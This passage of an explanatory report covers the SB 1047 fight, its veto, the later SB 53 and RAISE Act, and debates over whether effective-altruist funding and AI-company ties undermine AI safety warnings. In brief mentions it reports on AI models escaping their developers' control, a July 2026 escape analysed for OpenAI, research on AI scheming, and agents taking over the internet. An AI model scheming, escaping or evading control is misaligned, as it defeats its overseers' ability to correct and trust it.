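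Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for critical harm. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets blacked out, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who told officials about dangers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

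If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

### How legislators changed it

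Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the official history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some changes made it stricter. In June an Assembly committee added outside audits and removed an exemption for developers who judged their own models safe.

Most of the August changes weakened the bill, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) described them as an effort to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley. The marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that legislators deleted a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also let developers file an ordinary statement of compliance instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law.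 But legislators also moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that these concessions annoyed some people who wanted a strong law. They also won over Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes and now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

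### The campaign

In a press release, Scott Wiener's office called SB 1047 "light touch" and argued that the bill only wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do. The office also advertised the support of the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies later asked Newsom to sign the bill.

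Other prominent scientists opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Stanford's Fei-Fei Li. Li wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, in which developers publish a model for others to download and modify. But legislative staff had already explained in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that developers would need to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

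Open-source developers had a better complaint about fine-tuning, and the same staff partly agreed. Under the bill, a developer remained responsible for modified versions of its model unless whoever modified it used nearly a third as much computing power as the threshold for a new model. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but OpenAI had found that further training on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through further training up to the bill's limit. The August change to "reasonable care" reduced this problem but did not remove it.

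Start-up investors, led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, ran the loudest campaign. Y Combinator falsely warned that AI developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate how people might misuse their software. The bill at that stage required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but people commit perjury only if they swear to something they know is untrue, so a founder who honestly misjudged a risk would not have gone to prison. Wiener publicly corrected the claim, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause.

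KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, noted that many of the industry figures now dismissing the dangers as science fiction had raised safety concerns themselves. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Pelosi and the eight members all relied on Li's standing as a scientist.

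The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and Encode recruited more than 100 of the union's members to the campaign. Some of those actors dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk but still backed the bill.

Critics also accused supporters of conflicts of interest. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from mandatory audits. After opponents used this against the bill, Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the investors on the other side to do the same. Supporters made a similar charge against Li, whose start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz. Others claimed the largest AI companies wanted the bill because it would burden smaller competitors, but this was hard to reconcile with the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

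Both sides also fought over polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reported large majorities for the bill, and opponents objected to its wording. Pollsters for the California Chamber of Commerce told people that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and found much less support. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer description, and with that wording Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%. This is good evidence that the bill was popular with people who had heard a summary of it. Scott Wiener's office claimed overwhelming support in a press release, but many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before a pollster described it, and none of these polls measured trust in the bill's sponsors.

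### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

Press accounts of the Assembly vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 on the day, and others have reported 49 to 15. The first figure is probably an early count, since a bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly and members can add or change votes later. Two Republicans voted for the bill and seven Democrats voted against it. Another 15 members didn't vote, which in California has the same practical effect as voting no but attracts less attention.

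Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom's main objection was that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Decoder reported that he also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence.

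Supporters found this hard to take seriously. They had limited the bill to expensive models largely to protect start-ups, and hardly anyone in the debate had asked them to cover small ones. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Some supporters suspected that wealthy donors had persuaded Newsom, and named the investor Ron Conway, his longtime ally. If so, the advocates lost to people with better connections, and their loss is weak evidence of whether Newsom believed them.

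Nothing in Newsom's veto message suggested that he distrusted the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols. KQED reported that he had signed 17 other AI bills that year. He also asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to help develop better rules. The supporters clearly lost influence over this one decision, but the veto is weak evidence that he trusted them less.

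The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short, and the legislature did not attempt an override.

### Did the bill ask for too much?

The policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, thought the bill tried to do too much at once. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published the day after the veto, he called it sweeping, though its supporters often described it as light touch. The bill covered liability, customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblowers and public computing, but only liability had received much public debate. Ball took the near silence about data centres as a sign of how much the bill was attempting. He advised splitting it into smaller bills and concentrating on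 one issue, such as transparency, audits or whistleblowers.

The votes fit this view only partly. Four committees passed the bill with no votes against it between April and June, but every vote from July onwards had some opposition. If the size of the bill alone had caused that opposition, the August amendments that softened it should have reduced the number of votes against it. Instead, votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine. The more obvious change was that companies and investors had organised. They might have overlooked a smaller bill, or they might have fought any bill that gave California power over frontier models.

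Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a narrower criticism in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024). They argued that the bill attracted controversy partly because early versions contained unnecessary provisions, such as the perjury penalties, and unfamiliar legal language that could have greatly affected open models. The record supports them on perjury. The perjury clause gave opponents their most frightening claim, and legislators later removed the clause without changing what developers had to do to make a model safe.

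Kohler and Klaus also thought opponents should have said more precisely how severe, likely and imminent they expected harms to be, and supporters how far they were prepared to burden or limit development. People in the debate often forgot that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill would have clarified an existing duty more than it created a new one. Kohler and Klaus wanted future bills to keep SB 1047's approach of trusting companies but verifying what they do, and thought independent audits could be useful.

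Investors had plenty of reasons to spend money on elections even without SB 1047, so their spending is weak evidence for a stronger version of the complaint, that the bill hardened opposition to all later AI legislation. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill, helped fund the super PAC network Leading the Future a year later. By then, legislators in many states had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and Congress had just rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

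### Did it ask for too little?

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the bill was too timid to be convincing. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes his argument with a friend who helped draft it. During the drafting, Soares advised saying much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction and that averting the danger would take strong regulation. The drafters chose a milder bill, and the legislature then weakened it. After the veto, the friend concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a little weaker.

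Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would entrench existing technology companies. Soares believed politicians thought they were hearing about an ordinary young industry that some companies wanted to capture. He found that reaction reasonable because people who really thought everyone was about to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports, so the modest request made their warning look suspicious.

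Cruz and Vance are weak witnesses because both are federal politicians with no vote on a California bill. Some of the legislators who voted on it had seen the extinction argument. The Assembly committee's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies that warned of human extinction, and it quoted both the March 2023 letter and the May 2023 statement. The committee passed the bill 8 to 0. The analysis and the vote are also evidence that the two 2023 warnings reached legislators and had not made their signers look ridiculous.

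Soares also makes the bill sound weaker than it was. He says it more or less required annual safety reports, but it would also have prohibited the release of dangerously risky models and fined companies whose violations endangered the public. He is right that its text hardly sounded like an answer to extinction, since the legislature's findings mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the bill would not have required companies to stop building more capable models.

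Soares admits that he and his friend each saw the defeat of SB 1047 as support for what they already believed, so it did not favour either view. When prominent people later praised his book, the friend began to think plain warnings were more acceptable than expected, but was still unsure whether the bill should have been bolder, since what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

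Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. He began with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, then added transparency rules after Newsom's experts published their report in June. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. It was written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later spent heavily to defeat. The version that passed was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

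| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (as finally agreed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
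| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws mainly require large developers to describe their precautions and report serious incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Neither includes SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care. The laws follow Ball's advice to concentrate on transparency more closely than Kohler and Klaus's advice to keep outside verification. Although SB 53 demands less than SB 1047, it addresses loss of control more explicitly, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

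Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules, but both OpenAI and Meta made approving statements after he signed the bill. Hinton and Bengio backed the RAISE Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version Hochul signed, while asking for a federal law.

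### What did the defeat build?

SB 53 is the best evidence that the losing campaign built influence. Newsom set up his group of experts when he vetoed SB 1047, and its report gave him a reason to sign SB 53. The sponsors had learned where the opposition would come from. Nathan Calvin had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and he brought that experience to SB 53 at Encode. At least one critic of SB 1047, Ball, praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint and their respect for technical reality.

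The favours account of influence predicts that Wiener should have had more trouble passing SB 53 in 2025, because legislators had taken a contentious vote on SB 1047 the year before and got nothing for it when the bill died. But SB 53 also asked much less of them, which could explain why it passed. The sequence fits Peter Hurford's old advice to open with a large request and retreat to a smaller one. However, nobody seems to have planned it, and in experiments the technique works best when the second request follows immediately.

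The evidence that the bill's defeat built public support is weaker. A majority of Californians supported SB 1047 in the joint poll, but a poll taken at the end of a campaign cannot show that the campaign caused the support. Americans were already worried about AI in 2023, and the companies released much more powerful models between the two bills.

The campaign did bring new allies. Some left-wing writers who had suspected AI safety advocates of working for the technology companies saw them fight several of those companies. Actors and unions brought publicity and political experience. Ball thought such help was dangerous. He noticed that after the veto, some supporters talked about forming an alliance with unions, campaigners against disinformation and other critics of technology to back a much broader bill. One of them, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, had asked on social media whether people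 worried about existential risk should do this.

Ball admitted that this might work, but he hoped AI safety advocates would refuse. He saw them as mostly friendly to science and technology, and thought they would lose that character if they joined people who simply disliked AI. His warning fits the idea that people lose trust by taking sides. A legislator who thinks AI safety advocates want to make powerful technology safe might stop listening if they began to oppose AI in general, while a union leader might trust them more. Allying with people who don't believe in the danger could also make the danger look like an excuse.

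In California at least, the sponsors mostly took the approach Ball preferred. SB 53 was a narrow bill about frontier AI rather than the broad one he feared. Its success doesn't prove that a wide coalition would have failed, since the sponsors never tried one.

Wiener's career survived the fight. In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected him to the US House seat that Pelosi was giving up, even though she had opposed SB 1047 and many AI companies have offices in the city. But he was already well known for his work on housing and gay rights, so his victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of the bill. Bores's primary defeat that June is equally weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

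### Telling spent influence from invested influence

SB 53 passed, but it was a weaker bill, so both sides can explain its success. People who think SB 1047 asked for too much would expect a milder bill to do better, while those who think its defeat built influence would expect experienced sponsors to win the second time. Soares could reply that California still has no law that matches the danger he describes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare how the same people treated the same advocates before and after 2024.

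Some of that evidence is public. Researchers could take the 16 Assembly members who voted against SB 1047 and the 15 who didn't vote, and see how those still in office voted on SB 53. If many of them voted for it, the first fight had not left them unwilling to help. This would not show that they trusted the sponsors more, because they might have just liked the new text. A better comparison would look at how members and companies responded to provisions that appear in both bills, such as whistleblower protection.

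Officials' diaries and private recollections would reveal more about the sponsors' access to officials. If Newsom's staff met the sponsors less often after the veto, or began to check their technical claims with someone else, that would suggest lost trust. The fight probably raised the sponsors' standing if staff called them for advice while drafting the later bill. Lobbying records could show whether companies that fought SB 1047 later spent more against AI bills than similar companies that had stayed out of the fight.

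None of this would show what would have happened without SB 1047. A transparency bill might have passed in 2024 and saved a year, or it might have died in committee because few people had heard of the issue. Newsom might never have assembled his experts. The companies might have organised against state laws anyway, perhaps over a bill with a less determined author. Other states with similar bills aren't independent comparisons, because their legislators and lobbyists had watched what happened in Sacramento.

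## Do ties to effective altruism, its donors and AI companies discredit the warnings?

During the fight over SB 1047, opponents used Dan Hendrycks's shares in an AI safety company against him without finding a mistake in anything he had said. Many AI safety advocates are open to the same attack because effective altruist donors pay their salaries and AI companies employ their friends. A listener who learns this may trust them less even if all their warnings are sound.

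### How association lowers trust

Doctors trust a drug trial less when a drug company paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of trials of invented drugs. Each summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. Doctors discounted company-funded trials even when the methods were rigorous.

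Part of the objection is suspicion of motive, as with the biased adviser in Morris's model. But shared funding matters even if everybody is honest, because it reduces the number of independent judgements. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that a competent group would endorse a warning about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. If three groups investigate separately and all endorse the warning, the listener should be about 88% sure the danger is real. If the three are repeating one judgement, the listener should be only about 31% sure. If their donor supports only people who already believe in the danger, their agreement is no evidence, and the listener should stay at 10%.

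Learning about the donor can cancel an endorsement's value as evidence, but it gives no reason to think the danger is less likely than it seemed before the endorsement. People who expose a funding network often mistakenly treat it as a refutation of the warnings.

Scandal can also spread through a network, as Tirole's account of shared reputations predicts. For example, a student newspaper article, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists planned the campaign for a slowdown in 2026. It names, among others, Page Hedley, whose nonprofit supported an open letter by AI company employees that July. Its evidence against Hedley includes an account on an effective altruism forum, a conference talk in 2016, and a job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund linked to the fraudulent cryptocurrency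 exchange FTX. Hedley was a director there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. The article shows that many of these people knew each other, but past jobs and donations can't show that they planned the campaign.

### A small field with few funders

The complaint about networks is still partly right. Effective altruists supply a small share of global health funding but dominate AI safety funding, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

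The social ties are just as close. METR, whose report on Anthropic's progress prompted the alarmed forecasts of November 2026, began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the companies whose models they evaluate. Most of Transformer's interviewees thought people handled these conflicts in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check this.

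Close ties within the field speed up the work but narrow the range of views researchers hear. A team leader can hire someone he already knows without weeks of vetting, and findings that would take months to pass through a conference can reach the right people in a day. But when David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, keep reinventing existing methods. A group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, when committed researchers read too much into what the animals did. The critics wanted stricter evidence because they took the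 risk of scheming seriously.

Universities would not necessarily fix this. Peer review in machine learning is slow, and overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews. Taking a donor's money also does not make a group incompetent. OpenAI chose Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the escape of its models in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The Stanford Review put the resulting report on its list of suspicious events.

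### FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud, AFP's *Effective Altruism* recounts. FTX had also paid $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later investigated those payments.

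The trial proved Bankman-Fried's fraud. The allegation against effective altruism was that its leaders knew, or should have known, about it. Time reported in 2023 that several of them had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. Lawyers who investigated for Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the crime. Both accounts can be true, since people can ignore complaints about a man's honesty without knowing that he is stealing. If the leaders did this, it is fair to doubt their judgement of donors, but it gives little reason to doubt what they say about AI.

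Very few Americans know of effective altruism, so very few could have connected it with the warnings. A 2023 poll analysis, *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, estimated that about 3% had really heard of the movement, or 1% on a stricter test. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to know of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to know of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When people had to explain what effective altruism was, only 1% to 2% showed any real awareness of it.

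About two-thirds of those people liked effective altruism. Those who also knew of FTX rated it lower, at 4.4 against 5.6 on the stricter test, though people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in many ways. Both polls predate autumn 2026, when, as *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes, the Trump administration attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". More people have probably heard of it since.

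FTX did much more damage inside the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results from 2023, reports that over 30% of effective altruists had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Of 951 who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. The evidence about policymakers is hearsay. The post relays a claim that people in policy were unusually spooked and calls it plausible, but suggests that effective altruists who work in policy may overestimate how much outsiders care. Someone else in the movement reported that friendly organisations did not want to associate with it publicly.

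This qualifies the idea that shared reputations hurt most among people who know least about a field, because most Americans knew too little to blame one effective altruist for another's actions. People can only do that if they know enough to link two groups but too little to tell them apart, which probably describes many congressional staff and journalists better than it describes voters.

Hiring decisions can also renew effective altruism's link to the FTX fraud. Despite considerable uproar, Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted for her part in the fraud. Soon afterwards, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026), a left-wing attack on the movement's grants, carried her photograph.

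### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Many people concluded that effective altruists had tried to wreck the company because they feared its technology. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

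Little evidence supports that story. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page document for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

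Safety did play a part in Altman's firing. Toner later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever also testified that directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after the firing, which people who already suspected a plot could cite as support. But the directors hurt themselves most by explaining so little at the time, which left others to guess their motives from their acquaintances. Nobody measured how this affected trust in AI safety advocates, but the advocates clearly lost influence when Toner and McCauley left a board that had the power to stop the company.

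### Donor-funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding AI advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid its fellows while they worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December Politico reported that the research institute RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2024 Politico reported on the Future of Life Institute, which had received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin.

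The payments were real, and Open Philanthropy had published its own grants. Critics made the more serious allegation that the fellows were steering Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to the donors. The reporting documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not what effect they had. The evidence of influence was stronger for RAND, whose staff had worked on the text of the order, although the White House might have wanted the order's rules without them.

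AI companies used the same method. Politico also found that Google and Microsoft, among others, had helped pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Congressional staff lack technical knowledge, and somebody usually pays to supply it, so offices have reason to know who is paying, whichever side the money comes from.

The reports don't seem to have ended Horizon's access. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote after the 2024 election that Horizon's fellows regularly engaged with Republicans and would probably do so more.

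### How far should funders protect their reputation?

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post that announced this, mentioned research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern as a field the foundation would not enter. Commenters added wild animal and invertebrate welfare to the list, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said his group could no longer get grants either.

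Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments. When Habryka suggested that reputation was a main reason for cutting some areas of funding, Moskovitz first largely agreed, then withdrew part of his reply because readers had misunderstood it. He called "PR risk" too narrow a description. Credibility was only one of the limited resources he was weighing. He wrote that his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all more limited than his money, and that every grant used some of them. He had cut areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high, and he didn't think he could escape responsibility, reputational or otherwise, for what grantees did.

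Habryka called the policy a blacklist. He argued that people respect those who follow an argument to a socially awkward conclusion, and that odd-looking research had attracted several of the field's other large donors. He also thought that giving way to reputational threats would invite more of them. In the podcast post *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he says that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A listener who admitted knowing little of the background thought Moskovitz was instead declining to support people whose views he found immoral, and that citing reputation was a politer way to say so.

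Another commenter objected that most bad press about effective altruism had concerned FTX, billionaires and AI risk, but Good Ventures was keeping its AI work. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of publicity.

The caution extended to political advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said that his team recommended such work to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted that anyone would prepare a proposal after hearing that the largest funder was uninterested. He also expected Open Philanthropy's own estimates to become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong views, because its staff had to stay on good terms with their main donor. If he was right, protecting the field's reputation made the field more insular.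 A funder that mostly supports one political side also gives the other side a reason to suspect its grantees.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, reopening funding for work on digital minds and saying it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith in September 2026 that "being weird is a cost" but that unpopular causes with a strong ethical case are a natural job for philanthropy. He added that the effective altruist label now has "a lot of baggage".

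### Are the warnings a company plot?

Ties to AI companies raise a different suspicion, that a company might want the public to believe in the danger whether or not it exists. Donors who worry about AI, by contrast, might fund people who are too ready to believe in it. The two suspicions are easy to confuse because the donors' and companies' social circles overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew, once shared a home with Dario Amodei. He is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and works at Anthropic.

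*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of the charge and rejects them all. Some people think companies call their products dangerous to advertise them, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would seem capable of office work too. Others think talk of extinction distracts from harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is that companies seek regulatory capture, shaping regulation to suit themselves by persuading governments to trust only a few large developers.

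Alexander replies first that people with nothing to gain are just as worried. He cites Grace's survey of AI researchers, Hinton and Bengio, and people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Second, he says that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a recorded conversation in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and said on a podcast in 2017 that he worried about an arms race between developers. Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be extremely foolish.

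The first two replies refute the idea that companies invented the fear. An earlier forum post, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, also argued that most leading technology executives play the danger down. But Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, belongs to the network whose judgement is in question, as do several of the people he cites. So the examples of Kokotajlo and Christiano are good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence against groupthink.

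Sincerity in 2013 also doesn't show what a company wants from a particular law today. An executive can fear AI and still prefer the rules that hurt his rivals most. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo complained that he had seen little sign that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had considered how regulatory capture might make extinction more likely. Each bill has to be judged separately. SB 53 is a poor example of capture because its main duties fall on the largest developers. A licensing system that only the largest companies could afford would be a much better example of capture.

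Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the March 2023 letter, think the warnings are sincere but mistaken. They don't believe anyone organised the researchers who spoke up together in September 2026, although outsiders assumed somebody had because so many spoke at once. They also accept much of the case for preparation. In their view, governments badly underinvest in protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and even Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet deserves study. They disagree with the advocates about superintelligence and extinction.

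If they are right, the advocates' problem is competence, not honesty, and publishing a list of donors or giving up shares would not fix it. Advocates who keep proving their sincerity are answering only their cruder critics, the ones who doubt their honesty.

### Money in the Bores primary

Company money became much more visible in 2026. Leading the Future, funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, promised to keep Alex Bores out of Congress because of his work on the RAISE Act. Anthropic had given $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supported candidates on the other side, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*.

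*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported $19 million in spending for Bores and $8 million against him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put spending for Bores at more than $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First Action's network. On 23 June, Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, had co-sponsored Bores's bill, and was backed by a $10 million contribution from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and then pledged to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

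Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. He said the race had shown how much money AI safety advocates could raise, and that their pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, replied, "You only need to spin when you don’t succeed."

Carson had some evidence. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, and it did little to celebrate Bores's defeat. Even Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought the group might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher wanted a moratorium on data centres. But by then OpenAI and the White House had both become more open to regulation for their own reasons, so Carson can't claim all the credit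 for the industry's retreat. Nathan Calvin of Encode also said Leading the Future had lost its power to frighten politicians, but he was not a neutral judge.

Lasher's speech is more useful evidence about credibility. He supported the policy but rejected its sponsors, so the advocates got a sympathetic congressman who owed them nothing. He also treated the two sides as equivalent. Bores had argued that powerful AI needs safety rules, but because of Anthropic's money, his opponent could describe the contest as a quarrel between two companies.

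In *The Flood*, Leicht concludes from the race that if political money flows through a few conspicuous organisations, opponents can easily describe them, raise money against them and run advertisements about them. Opponents can turn a race into a story about outside influence with much less money than those organisations spend. He reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates refused to discuss it. The advocates may have frightened off potential allies as well as opponents.

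Leicht gives a second example of narrowness. Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, had drafted a bill that combined stronger federal safety rules with limits on state AI laws. A safety group connected to Public First responded with advertisements against the Democrat, Lori Trahan, one of which ended with images of a vigil for dead children. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and doubts that it would have passed anyway, but he worries about what the next politician with an unusual safety proposal will conclude.

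### Disclosure, more donors, or distance

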